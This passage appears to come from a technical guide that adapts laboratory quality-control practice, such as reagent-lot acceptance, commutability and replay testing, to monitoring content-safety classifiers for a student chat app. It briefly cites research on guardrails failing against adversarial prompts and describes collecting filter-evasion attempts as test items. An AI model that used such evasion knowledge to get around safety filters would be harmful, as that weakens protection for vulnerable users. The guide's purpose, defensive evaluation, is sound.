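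These acceptance limits apply in one direction only. CMS defines an acceptance limit for laboratories as an equal tolerance above and below a target, since a cholesterol result can be wrong either way. A rise in recall to 95% is no reason for the chat app to reject a classifier, but its operator should still investigate, because a rise that large suggests the provider has changed something.

### Measuring by category and language

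An overall limit can hide a large drop in recall for one category. Suppose 50 of the 500 harmful messages each day concern self-harm, and the classifier catches 45 of them. After an update it catches only 20, so recall for self-harm drops from 90% to 40%. If every other category stays the same, the total caught falls from 450 to 425, so overall recall is exactly 85% and the classifier still passes.

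The company therefore needs separate figures, and for serious categories separate limits. Languages need the same treatment, because a classifier that works well in English may do badly in Portuguese. The laboratory's list of performance characteristics is a useful guide to what else to measure:

| Characteristic | In a laboratory | For the chat app |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Agreement with a reference material or a trusted method | Recall and false-positive rate against the company's own labels |
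| Precision | Agreement between repeated measurements | Spread of scores when it sends the same message many times |
| Sensitivity | Smallest detectable amount | Mildest breach of its policy that reaches the threshold |
| Specificity | Response to interfering substances | Scores for harmless messages that look harmful, such as quotations or slang |
| Reportable range | Highest and lowest reliable values | Message lengths, languages and file types that get usable scores |
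| Normal values | Usual results in the laboratory's patients | Usual scores for harmless messages between its students |

The comparison is weakest for accuracy because the company can only compare scores with its own labels, and people applying a written policy will disagree about some messages. The company should record the policy version with each label so that it can tell a change in the classifier from a change in its own policy.

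A filter can block a message on one attempt and allow it on the next. Azure's filter blocked Donoher's prompt about 60% of the time. This lack of precision is easy to overlook because people expect software to give the same answer twice. CMS advises laboratories to measure a control at least 20 times before calculating its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread. Most deployers can afford to send each message 20 times. They should spread the requests over several days, since a single batch won't reveal day-to-day differences.

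The company also needs to test its own code. CMS requires laboratories to check any calculation in their computer systems before they use it on patients' results. For the chat app, the equivalent check is to confirm that a score of exactly 0.50 goes to a reviewer, that 0.80 leads to a block, and that a missing score doesn't count as zero.

### What to store

Laboratories have to record the actual measurement for a control, not just whether it passed. A deployer should likewise store every score the provider returns for its test messages. If it stores only "flagged" or "allowed", it won't notice that the score for a threat has fallen from 0.93 to 0.52, and it can't work out which messages a different threshold would have flagged.

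Each record also needs enough context for someone to interpret it a year later. For the chat app, that includes:

- the exact text sent, its language, its human label and the version of the labelling policy
- all category scores and the provider's own flags
- the date and time, the address of the service and the region that handled the request
- the model name in the request and the one in the reply, plus any guardrail or filter version
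- the thresholds in force and the version of the company's own code

Laboratories must also keep each written procedure with the dates they started and stopped using it, and their director must sign and date every change before it takes effect. A deployer can similarly name one person to approve thresholds and limits.

That person should sign the limits before anyone sees results from a new version. *Sample size, power and effect size revisited* (Serdar, Cihan and colleagues, 2020) gives the same advice for laboratory verification. Otherwise, when a new version has a recall of 84% against a minimum of 85%, someone will argue that the gap is small, the other figures look fine and switching would be expensive. The company may have good reasons to accept that version, but it should record the decision as an exception.

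### How laboratories decide whether to accept a new lot

A limit on true performance isn't yet a decision rule, because a deployer only ever sees a measurement of that performance, with some error in it. CLSI's guideline EP26 deals with this problem for reagent lots. As Johansen, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change*, set it out, the laboratory does the difficult part once for each test, before any new lot arrives. It chooses the following:

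- The critical difference is the smallest change in patients' results that would matter medically.
- The rejection limit is the measured difference at which the laboratory turns the lot down. It is smaller than the critical difference.
- The sample size is the number of patient samples to test with both lots. It has to be large enough to give the laboratory the power it wants, meaning the probability of rejecting a lot that is off by the full critical difference. Laboratories usually aim for 80% or 90%.

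When a new lot arrives, the laboratory measures the samples with the old and new reagents, averages the differences and compares the average with the rejection limit.

The rejection limit has to be smaller than the critical difference because of measurement error. If a laboratory rejected a lot only when the measured difference exceeded the critical difference, a lot that was off by exactly that amount would pass about half the time, since its measured difference would fall below the limit about as often as above it.

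Serdar and colleagues reproduce the guideline's example for blood glucose. At a low glucose level of 2.77 mmol/L, the critical difference is 0.33, six times the test's standard deviation of 0.055. With the rejection limit at 0.2, testing a single patient sample has a 95.5% chance of detecting a lot that is off by 0.33.

Few tests are that precise. In another of the guideline's examples, the critical difference is only three times the noise. The laboratory then needs three samples and a rejection limit at 60% of the critical difference, which gives a power of 92.9%. The same figures imply that the laboratory would reject an unchanged lot just under 3% of the time.

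If the critical difference is only 1.5 times the noise, the requirement rises to ten samples, and then to 114 if about a tenth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from differences between runs. More samples in the same run can't average out an error that they all share. The same would apply to a classifier whose scores varied from day to day, so a deployer could waste a lot of effort by sending thousands of messages on one afternoon.

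EP26 also applies to tests that turn a number into a yes or no at a cut-off, as the chat app does with its scores. It isn't meant for tests that report only yes or no. A deployer that receives only flags from its provider can still count errors, but it can't see scores drifting towards the threshold.

### A trial on 16 laboratory tests

Adopting EP26 changes how many samples a laboratory uses and how strictly it judges new reagent lots, but there's less evidence that it catches more bad lots. *Research and discussion on the evaluation scheme of reagent lot-to-lot differences* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports applying the guideline's first edition to 16 tests, mostly for hormones and tumour markers. The laboratory had been using five patient samples from across the measuring range for every test. It accepted a new lot if the results for at least four samples differed between the old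 and new lots by no more than a third of the total error that Chinese quality standards allow.

EP26 required 3 to 12 samples per test, and more than five for six of the tests. The limits became wider for 11 tests and narrower for four, and stayed the same for one. Tao and colleagues then applied the new limits to results from 2019, and the two methods gave the same verdict in all 32 comparisons.

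The agreement is weak evidence because every lot passed under both methods, so a rule that accepted everything would also have scored 32 out of 32. Many of the comparisons also used a single old sample where EP26 called for two or more. Finding out which method is better at catching bad lots would require testing both on lots known to be bad.

Only 62 of the laboratory's 245 earlier measurements (25.3%) were near a level at which a doctor would make a different decision. A small shift in the others wouldn't have affected anyone's treatment. The chat app's equivalent levels are 0.50 and 0.80, and a test set full of obvious threats and obvious small talk would have too few scores near them.

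The trial also shows how a statistical method can produce the wrong limit. Tao and colleagues set the critical difference at 4.36 times each test's own noise, without considering how a change would affect patients. This avoided relying on other laboratories' opinions, but it gave noisier tests looser limits. For low levels of progesterone and high levels of vitamin B12, the limit more than doubled. They suspected that their noise estimates were too high because they included differences between past lots. If so, the laboratory would have tolerated larger differences between lots because earlier lots had differed. A deployer would make the same mistake if it based its limits on its classifier's past variation, since the least stable provider would then get the loosest limits.

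### The trouble with a flat 10% rule

Many laboratories skip all this and accept any new lot that changes patients' results by less than 10%. *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change* describes this as a general criterion, along with a requirement that controls stay within two standard deviations of their target. According to Serdar and colleagues, some people find EP26 too complicated and prefer Mayo Laboratories' method, which compares 20 patient samples and requires, among other conditions, that the averages differ by less than 10%.

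A reader of *CAP Today*, a magazine for pathologists, asked whether a 10% difference was acceptable for every test. Suh-Lailam and Schmotzer replied that this limit could be too strict for some tests and too lax for others. They wrote that no universal criterion exists and that each laboratory director should work out how large a difference might change a patient's treatment.

The chat app's figures show both failures of a flat rule, which treats all 10% relative changes alike. A 10% relative drop in recall, from 90% to 81%, would mean 95 missed messages a day, well above the 75 the company will accept. A 10% relative rise in the false-positive rate, from 1% to 1.1%, would add only about 100 false flags, which the reviewers could easily handle.

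The rule is worse if it means ten percentage points, because the false-positive rate could then reach 11% and the reviewers would face almost 11,000 false flags a day.

Applying the rule to the scores doesn't help either. If a harmful message's score drops from 0.53 to 0.49, the change is less than 8%, but the message now goes straight to a student.

Anyone can start using a flat rule today, and it would be better than having no limits. But the chat app needed only a reviewer headcount and one uncomfortable meeting to set its own limits.

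### How many test messages are enough

Three samples can be enough for a laboratory because each one gives a precise measurement of the difference between two lots. A labelled message contributes much less to an estimate of recall, since the classifier either catches it or misses it, so deployers need hundreds or thousands of messages.

For a rate *p* measured on *n* randomly chosen messages, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

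1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the classifier's measured recall is 90% on 500 harmful messages, the margin of error is 2.6 percentage points, so its true recall in the chat app is probably between 87.4% and 92.6%. If its measured false-positive rate is 1% on 5,000 harmless messages, the margin is 0.28 points, so the true rate is probably between 0.72% and 1.28%. Both ranges lie inside the acceptance limits, so the company can be fairly confident that the classifier is acceptable at the start. With only 100 harmful messages, the range for recall would be about 84% to 96%, and the classifier might already be below the limit on the first day.

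Laboratory guidelines often recommend fewer samples than this. For yes-or-no tests, Serdar and colleagues cite a CLSI recommendation of at least 50 positive and 50 negative samples. With 50 harmful messages, the chat app's recall estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 90% recall from 85%.

The company can now apply the logic of EP26 to its own limits. It wants about a 90% chance of rejecting a new version whose true performance is only just at the limit. For fresh random samples of the same sizes, the calculation gives these rules:

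| | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current performance | 90% | 1% |
| Acceptance limit | 85% | 1.5% |
| Test messages | 500 harmful | 5,000 harmless |
| Reject the new version if it flags | 435 or fewer | 64 or more |
| Chance of rejecting a version exactly at the limit | 91% | 91% |
| Chance of rejecting a version that performs as now | 2% | 3% |

The company rejects a version whose measured recall is 87% or lower, although its limit for true recall is 85%. The gap allows for sampling error, as a laboratory's rejection limit does. If the company rejected only versions with a measured recall below 85%, a version whose true recall was exactly 85% would pass about half the time.

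The calculation treats the current recall of 90% as exact, although it is an estimate. However, the company can send the same stored messages to both versions, so chance differences between two samples don't affect the comparison.

Measuring each category and language separately soon requires a lot of labelling. If the company wanted 500 harmful messages for each combination of four categories and three languages, it would need 6,000, which is how many harmful messages its students send in 12 days. It would have to find them among 1.2 million messages, and taking only those the classifier had already flagged would leave out all its misses. Most companies will have to accept wide margins of error for mild categories and save their labelling effort for those where a missed message could lead to a death.

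Even a classifier with a perfect score in such a category may still miss some messages. Suppose the company collects 300 messages in which students describe a plan to kill themselves, and the classifier flags them all. A classifier that misses 1% of such messages would still flag all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The company can therefore conclude only that the miss rate is below about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. If students send 20 such messages a day, a 1% miss rate would mean one miss every five days on average. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,000 such messages without a miss.

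## Building a reference set that behaves like real traffic

On 16 November 2017, both controls at a hospital laboratory in Nanjing passed, but staff noticed that several patients' creatinine results didn't fit their symptoms or earlier results. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a falsely high reading can make healthy kidneys look diseased. A technician had started a new reagent lot by accident and skipped the usual comparison with the old one.

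The laboratory then measured the controls and 20 patient samples with both lots. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift*, report that the controls moved by 0.3% and 1.0%, while the patient samples moved by 34% on average. Half of the patient samples exceeded the 12% error that Chinese standards allow. The laboratory caught the mistake before it sent out any reports, and retested 360 patients' samples with the old lot. (The day's median patient result had also jumped.)

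Concentration alone doesn't explain why the controls missed the change. One control measured 135 µmol/L with the old lot and hardly changed with the new one, while a patient sample at 132 rose 80% to 237. Another patient's sample, at 134, rose only 6%. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* (Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues, 2021) advises laboratories to use controls that don't come from the reagent supplier. The Nanjing laboratory already did this, and its controls still missed the change.

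The controls lacked commutability, which means they did not respond to a change of method as real samples do. Processing is a common cause. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, describe how the makers of three blood reference materials broke open the blood cells, added calcium and metals, and freeze-dried the result. Any of these steps could make the material react differently from fresh blood. Commutability is also specific to a pair of methods, so a control can respond like patient samples when a laboratory switches from lot A to lot B but not when it switches from B to C.

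The Nanjing case was extreme, but the problem behind it is common. *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (2011) covers 661 lot changes and 1,483 comparisons between a control and patient samples that went through the same change. In 40.9% of those comparisons, the difference between the control's shift and the patient samples' shift was statistically significant. The figure was 37.7% when the control had shifted by less than one standard deviation, which most laboratories would find reassuring, and 57.0% when it had shifted further, so a large shift in the control didn't reliably indicate a similar shift in patient results either. Chance alone would produce about 5%, and some of the differences were probably too small to affect a patient.

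### Why public benchmarks make poor controls

A deployer's nearest equivalent to a manufactured control is a public benchmark, such as ToxiGen or a list of insults that repeats one sentence with different group names. Public benchmarks are free and labelled, and they contain no private messages from the deployer's customers. Laboratories have similar reasons for using processed controls. According to *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment*, organisers of laboratory comparisons typically send out pooled, spiked or freeze-dried specimens because they need large, stable quantities.

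If the provider trained its classifier on a benchmark, a new version might still score well on that benchmark while doing badly on real traffic. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available safety classifiers on published prompts and on 145 new ones. The classifier with the best overall accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Training on the published prompts would explain such a drop, but Young couldn't prove it, and the new prompts were deliberately subtle. The comparison also exaggerates the drop for lenient classifiers, because the published prompts included hundreds of harmless chats and the new ones almost none.

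The other risk is that a benchmark doesn't resemble what users write. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day. The average precision of hate-speech classifiers (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 87.2% on templated sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of this gap arises because average precision falls as hateful content becomes rarer, and only about 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. But the content also differed. In two thirds of the languages and countries, political hate made up a much larger share of the hateful tweets than of the academic datasets.

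Neither study followed a classifier through an update, so neither shows benchmark scores staying the same while scores on real traffic changed. Benchmark scores can also change more than traffic scores. When Perspective changed, scores on RealToxicityPrompts probably fell further than scores on ordinary web text because of how the benchmark's sentences were chosen.

Benchmarks can still serve as a simple alarm. Giannoli and colleagues accept a non-commutable control for monitoring a method's consistency, provided it is more sensitive to problems than patient samples are. A deployer can keep a few hundred benchmark items for the same purpose if they meet the same condition, but it shouldn't rely on them to decide whether its product is safe.

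It needs its own users' messages for that decision. The laboratory equivalent is leftover patient samples. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2014) compared four manufacturers' tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Pools of leftover patient serum were commutable for all six pairs of tests, and commercial controls for none. The controls' errors ranged from −83% to 944%. The researchers had frozen, thawed, mixed and filtered the leftover serum, so real samples can remain commutable after some processing.

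### Testing whether the set moves with traffic

A deployer can test commutability directly when it knows a version has changed. Suppose the provider of the student chat app's classifier announces a new dated model and serves the old one alongside it for a month. The deployer takes 200 reference messages that the old model scored between 0.40 and 0.60, and 200 messages from this week's traffic in the same score range with a similar mix of languages. It sends all 400 to both models and calculates how far each score moves. The new messages don't need labels, because the test compares score changes rather than errors.

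The company needs a limit for how far the two groups may differ. Miller, Schimmel and colleagues (2018), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1*, advise laboratories to fix it beforehand and to base it on medical decisions, not on the scatter of the results. The company decides that the average movements may differ by at most 0.03. If individual movements have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

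1.96 × 0.10 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 0.02

The test can then end in three ways:

| Average movement, reference items | Average movement, this week's traffic | Likely range of the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.02 to 0.02 | commutable |
| −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.00 to 0.04 | inconclusive |
| −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.05 to 0.09 | not commutable |

In the bottom row, a threat from this week that used to score 0.55 now scores about 0.47 and reaches a student. A reference message that used to score 0.55 now scores 0.54, and the company still counts it as caught.

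Inconclusive results are common in laboratories. Linsinger and colleagues measured six samples of each blood material and could not reach a verdict for most of the metals. They calculated that about 20 samples would be enough in most cases, but that lead in one material would require more than 80,000. They then widened the limit and declared the materials suitable. Miller and colleagues allow this when no material can meet the original limit, but a deployer can more easily send more messages, since each one costs little. With 800 messages in each group, the company's margin shrinks to 0.01.

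An average can hide large differences, such as the 80% and 6% rises in the two patient samples. The company should also compare how many messages in each group crossed a threshold.

A pass applies only to the two versions tested. Miller and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment after a substantial change, such as a new reagent formulation. A new classifier version is often a substantial change, so a deployer should repeat the test at every change it knows about. After a silent update, the deployer can no longer query the old model, but it has the old scores for recent messages because the app scored them when students sent them. If the deployer still has the text, it can resend those messages and run the same comparison.

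### Choosing the messages

The company's acceptance rules are designed for random samples of 500 harmful and 5,000 harmless messages. Harmless messages are easy to get, but only 0.5% of traffic is harmful, so finding 500 harmful messages by plain random sampling would mean labelling about 100,000 messages.

Sampling by score cuts the work. Suppose that 100,000 messages, collected over several weeks so that one unusual day can't distort them, divide like this:

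| Score | Messages | Harmful | Messages the company labels | Harmful messages it finds | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or more | 1,445 | 450 | 1,445 | 450 | 1 |
| 0.20 to just under 0.50 | 2,555 | 40 | 2,555 | 40 | 1 |
| under 0.20 | 96,000 | 10 | 9,600 | about 1 | 10 |

The company labels 13,600 messages. It samples only a tenth of the lowest band, so each harmful message it finds there counts ten times. Recall is 450 / (450 + 40 + 10), or 90%. The estimate is weakest in the lowest band, because the 10 comes from a single sampled message. If the sample had contained no harmful messages from that band, the estimate would be 91.8%, and with two it would be 88.2%.

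Within each score band, the company should also sample by category, language and length. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that safety classifiers' performance varies substantially between risk categories. Tonneau and colleagues found that the best average precision on random tweets was 23.1% across five European languages but 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Length matters because a very short message gives the classifier little context, while the app may have to split a very long one. If the company adds 150 extra self-harm messages to measure that category properly, it has to give them less weight when calculating overall recall, or leave them out.

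This part of the set represents ordinary traffic. A second part should consist of difficult messages, and the company should report its results separately, because results on difficult messages are a poor measure of average performance.

Many of the reference messages should have scores near a threshold, as Giannoli and colleagues recommend controls close to medical decision levels. Suppose the company picks 200 messages with scores spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55. If every score drops by 0.03, about 60 of them fall below the threshold of 0.50, while an obvious threat at 0.95 remains flagged. The company should pick another 200 around 0.80, where the app starts blocking.

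These messages are useful for detecting a change but not for judging whether it was an improvement. As with RealToxicityPrompts, the old scores determined the selection, so even an equally good classifier would move many of them across the threshold. Picking harmful messages because the old classifier missed them creates a similar bias, since almost any new classifier will catch some of them and look better.

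The difficult part of the set also needs harmless messages that look harmful. Many of the high-scoring neutral tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied quoted or mentioned hate speech. In a chat app, a student might quote an insult to report it. The Portuguese message about clocking in for work is another good candidate.

Finally, the company should add recent attempts to get round the filter, taken from user reports and moderators' notes. These include only the misses that somebody noticed. To find others, the company can search the allowed messages for ones similar in meaning to those it has already removed. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, did this with posts from the social network Bluesky. Only 2.7% of random posts broke the platform's rules, compared with 34.6% of the unmoderated posts most similar to moderated ones. At those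 rates, finding 100 violations would mean reviewing about 3,700 random posts or 290 similar ones.

A similarity search won't find new kinds of abuse, however. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to the existing reference set, so that experts can label the least likely items first. Pinterest also sorts content into 256 groups by meaning and counts how many the set covers, to see what is still missing. A company the size of the chat app could do something similar with far fewer groups.

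### Labels, and how far to trust them

Companies that sell reference materials must show that each material has a well-supported assigned value, that its units are alike and that it stays stable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) extends these ideas to properties that aren't quantities, such as a plant's species, in *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024). For these properties, the standard uses "confidence" instead of measurement uncertainty. A human label on a message is also a qualitative value, but confidence in it is harder to establish because the label depends on a written policy.

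Several people should label each message independently, following the policy rather than their own taste. Tonneau and colleagues had three people label each tweet and trained them until their agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All three then agreed on 93.4% of the tweets.

That percentage is less impressive than it looks, because most tweets are plainly harmless. Suppose two of the company's labellers each read the same 1,000 messages and mark five as harmful, but not one of the five is the same. They still agree on 990 messages, or 99%. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, exposes the problem:

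κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.99, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each mark 0.5% of messages at random would agree 0.995² + 0.005² of the time, or 99.005%. Kappa is therefore slightly below zero, and the labels are useless for measuring recall. Majumdar and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.813, but violations were much more common in the posts they studied than in ordinary traffic.

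*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes sending cases to a larger group of experts when labellers disagree, and taking a majority vote if the experts can't agree either. Sometimes the policy doesn't determine the right label. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) has a separate label for these cases, "underdetermined", which the company could use to find gaps in its policy.

The company should keep every labeller's vote as well as the final label. Dropping the disputed messages would make the classifier look better than it is. Tonneau and colleagues found that labellers were more likely to have disagreed on the hateful tweets that classifiers missed. Suppose all three of the company's labellers agree on 400 of its 500 harmful messages, and the classifier catches 380 of those but only 70 of the other 100. Recall is 90% on the full set and 95% without the disputed messages. Reporting both figures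 shows how much the disputed messages affect recall.

Wrong labels can lower measured recall as much as a bad update can. If 25 of the 500 messages labeled harmful were really harmless and the classifier correctly let them through, a true recall of 90% would be measured as 85.5%, and the company would reject a version that performed exactly as before. Its staff should therefore recheck the labels of the messages the classifier missed. They should also recheck a sample of the ones it caught, because correcting only the apparent misses would inflate measured recall.

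Copies of a text can be identical, unless a database strips out emoji or changes accented letters, or someone tampers with them. Uniformity matters more when the company divides its reference set. Each portion should give about the same recall as the whole, so the company should divide the messages at random within each category, language and score band.

The comparison with laboratory materials is weakest on stability. A stored message doesn't decay like a blood sample, but its label can become wrong as soon as the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) notes that small clauses in a policy can change the correct answer for an image. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a benchmark of posts from the Chinese platform RedNote in which policy revisions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total.

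Pinterest deals with this by having experts relabel its reference set under each new policy and comparing the two sets of labels. The chat app's operator can do the same. Because it has stored every score, it can also recalculate the old classifier's recall under the new policy, even if the provider has withdrawn that classifier.

### Private messages and illegal material

Zhang and colleagues removed patients' identities when they collected the leftover serum samples, and an ethics committee approved the study. Students' messages need more care because they are harder to make anonymous. A student's account of a bad week can identify its writer even without a name.

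Before collecting anything, the company should get legal advice on whether it may use students' messages for testing, how long it may keep them and who may read them, especially if some students are children. It should store the reference set separately from user accounts. It should also keep spare messages, because it may have to delete one if the student who wrote it asks. The people who label the messages need protection too. Tonneau and colleagues told their labelers what to expect and let them stop at any time.

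Removing personal details can reduce commutability, much as processing does in a blood sample. Tonneau and colleagues replaced every username with the same placeholder before releasing their tweets. A classifier might score a threat against a placeholder differently from a threat against a named person, so an invented name is probably a better substitute. The company can check by sending the original and edited messages to the classifier on the same day, before deleting the original. If the two scores differ by more than the scores from sending one message repeatedly, the edit has changed the sample and the company should try a different edit.

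Some material shouldn't be in the set. Many countries make it a crime to possess or pass on sexual images of children, and wanting to test a filter is generally no excuse. The company must not collect such images, keep them for testing or send them to a provider as test items. Staff who come across one should follow the legally required reporting procedure. Possessing certain terrorist material is also a crime in some countries.

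The company can test these categories only for false positives, using lawful messages such as a student's question about how to report abuse. It has to get evidence about recall from organisations with legal authority to hold the material. This gap is a concern because misses in these categories are among the most harmful.

### Keeping part of the set sealed

Every time the company tests the classifier, it sends its reference messages to the provider. The provider has already received most of them once as ordinary traffic, but repetition makes them stand out. If the provider trains on customers' content, a message that arrives every week may influence the next version more than one that arrived once. The classifier could then improve on the reference set without improving on anything else, even if the provider did not intend it.

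The company should find out whether the provider keeps customers' content and may train on it, and opt out if it can. It should never send the labels, and it shouldn't publish the set.

The company should also keep a sealed part of the set out of routine tests. Suppose this part contains another 250 harmful messages, chosen and labelled in the same way as the main 500. The company already has a score for each message from the day a student sent it, so it doesn't have to resend them to get a baseline. It opens the sealed part only for important decisions, such as whether to accept a new version.

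If recall is 90% on the main part and 80% on the sealed part, the main part has probably become too familiar. With this many messages, the margin of error for the difference is about 5.6 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. After using the sealed part a few times, the company should move those messages to the main part and seal new ones.

### Replacing old messages

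Even a set that never leaks goes out of date. Students pick up new slang, and people who want to get round the filter stop using tricks that no longer work. The company could replace the oldest quarter of the set every three months, so no message stays in it for much more than a year.

Laboratories face a similar problem when a batch of controls runs out. Giannoli and colleagues recommend running the old and new batches side by side, for about ten days if the laboratory uses each batch for a long time. They consider it unacceptable to start a new batch without evaluating it, because if the reagent deteriorated at the same time, nobody could tell the two effects apart. For the same reason, the chat app's operator should send old and new messages to the same version of the classifier for ten days before retiring the old ones. If it suspects an update during that period, it should keep the old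 messages and restart the overlap.

The overlap gives the new messages their own baseline, but a deployer can't simply accept that baseline as a laboratory can. When a laboratory's new control gives a lower reading than its old one, the laboratory can record the new target value, because the two batches may contain different amounts of the substance. Suppose the company neglected its set for two years and then replaced all of it, and during the overlap the same classifier has a recall of 90% on the old messages and 84% on the new ones. The company can use 84% as the starting point for detecting later changes. But if the new messages represent current traffic, its estimated recall is now below the 85% minimum, and the product needs fixing even though the provider hasn't changed anything.

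Retired messages are still useful if the company may lawfully keep them. Pinterest tests its labelling model on the newest items to see whether it copes with changing content, and on a fixed older version of the set to detect technical changes. The chat app's operator can likewise keep a few hundred retired messages as a fixed archive. Their scores should change only if the classifier or the software around it has changed.

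## Replaying the reference set to detect a change

A replay sends the reference set to the classifier again and compares the new results with the stored ones. Pozzobon and colleagues in effect did this in 2023 when they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which others had scored more than two years earlier. The average toxicity score had fallen by 34%, but they couldn't tell in which month it fell. A deployer that replays its own set every day can often date a change to within a day.

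The student chat app's operator doesn't have to send everything each time. It makes a daily panel of 400 messages, the 200 that scored close to 0.50 and the 200 that scored close to 0.80. It replays the 500 harmful and 5,000 harmless messages once a week. Each replay follows the same steps:

1. A script sends every message exactly as before, with the same model name, settings and region.
2. The script stores the results with the same details as the original records.
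3. The script compares the new results with the stored ones.
4. If the difference exceeds a limit that the company fixed in advance, a named person repeats the panel once. If the difference persists, that person runs the full set.

To fix that limit, the company has to know how much the scores move when nothing has changed.

### Measuring ordinary noise first

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, describe what can happen without this step. They used a language model to judge texts, asking it to rank ten candidates in each of 100 requests. They had decided beforehand that at least 99 rankings must stay the same when they sent the same requests again the next day, but only 78 did.

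That probably wasn't an overnight update, although it looks like one. When the researchers later sent the same requests five times a day on two days, rankings from the same day matched 80.5% of the time and rankings from different days matched 80.0% of the time. The judge's rankings varied so much, even within a day, that it could not have met the 99% limit. The researchers discovered this through a pilot that cost 3 yuan, after they had already made almost 53,000 requests.

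A ranking of ten is a strict test because one swap counts as a mismatch. The judge's first choice stayed the same about 95% of the time, and a moderation flag should also be steadier than a full ranking. It can still vary. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, sent 2,332 synthetic messages three times in one day to Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens for fraud and bullying. The service gave 74 of them (3.2%) a different decision in at least one run. (Tuteliq engaged the company that funded the study.)

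Noise also depends on when the deployer measures it. Zhu and Zhang ran one judge on their own server and found that repeated rankings disagreed 1.3% of the time when the server was quiet and 10.8% when it was busy. The details that providers return with each reply were a poor guide to stability. All the recorded details stayed constant while 22 of the 100 rankings changed. OpenAI's system "fingerprint" took 19 values in one day, but replies with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than replies with different ones.

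The chat app's operator therefore sends its panel once a day for 20 days, at different hours and from every region its product uses. Giannoli and colleagues cite similar numbers for a new laboratory control: 10 measurements over 10 days to set the target value and 20 to set the standard deviation (SD), with revisions after a few weeks. The operator stores each message's average over the 20 days as its score. Before using the results, it compares the first ten days with the last ten, in case a classifier update partway through inflated the SD.

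Suppose a single message's score has an SD of 0.02 from day to day. If the 200 messages near 0.50 varied independently, their daily average would have an SD of 0.02/√200, or 0.0014. The company measures an SD of 0.005 because on some days all the scores are slightly high or slightly low together, so it has to base its limits on 0.005.

### Comparing a replay with the stored results

Some classifiers return exactly the same score every time for the same input. If 20 days of repeats show no difference in any decimal place, the company can treat any new value as a sign of a change. A move from 0.5312 to 0.5311 may only reflect new hardware, so the company should also record how far the scores moved.

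If the scores vary, the company can run a paired test, which subtracts each message's stored score from its new one. For *n* messages with an average difference *d* and an SD of the differences *s*, the test statistic is

*t* = *d* / (*s* / √*n*)

The paired test is reliable only if the noise measurements show little tendency for the messages' scores to move together. Suppose the 200 messages near 0.50 score an average of 0.012 lower than usual one morning, and the differences have an SD of 0.04. Then *t* is −4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 replays if the scores varied independently. But these scores do move together, and their daily average ordinarily has an SD of 0.005. The drop is 2.4 times that SD, and a change that large happens about six days a year without any update.

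An average can also hide changes that cancel out. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracks chatbots' daily ratings of presidential actions and plots the average absolute score, because positive and negative ratings cancel in an ordinary average. The daily averages of chatbot responses show abrupt changes, three of which were confirmed statistically. The chat app's operator should likewise track the average size of the score differences, ignoring their direction. An update that raised harassment scores and lowered violence scores by the same amount would still show up.

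To check a single message, the company can use a rule that Giannoli and colleagues give for retesting a patient's sample, which allows a difference of up to 2.8 SDs between two readings. The 2.8 is 1.96 × √2, because the difference between two readings has an SD √2 times that of one reading. If one reading has an SD of 0.02, the limit is 0.056. About 5% of unchanged messages will exceed this limit by chance, so about ten out of 200 is normal, but 40 would suggest that the classifier has changed.

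A deployer that gets only flags has to count changed decisions. Tuzhykov's study contains a good example. After the three identical runs, Tuteliq brought out a new release, and the next run gave these results for 443 messages sent in exactly the same way:

| Comparison | Harmful messages that gained a flag | Harmful messages that lost one | Harmless messages that gained a flag | Harmless messages that lost one |
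|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same release, two runs | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Old release and new release | 18 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The total number of changed decisions rose from 7 to 24. The direction of the changes can also be evidence of an update. If the classifier hasn't changed, a harmful message whose decision differs between two runs is equally likely to have gained or lost its flag. Under McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would then happen about once in 2,500 comparisons. A deployer needs both the total and the direction because an update could add 20 flags and remove 20 others, with no net change in the number of flags.

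Tuteliq's new release kept the same model and changed only the software that prepares requests and turns the model's output into a reply. A deployer that checked only for a new model would have missed the change.

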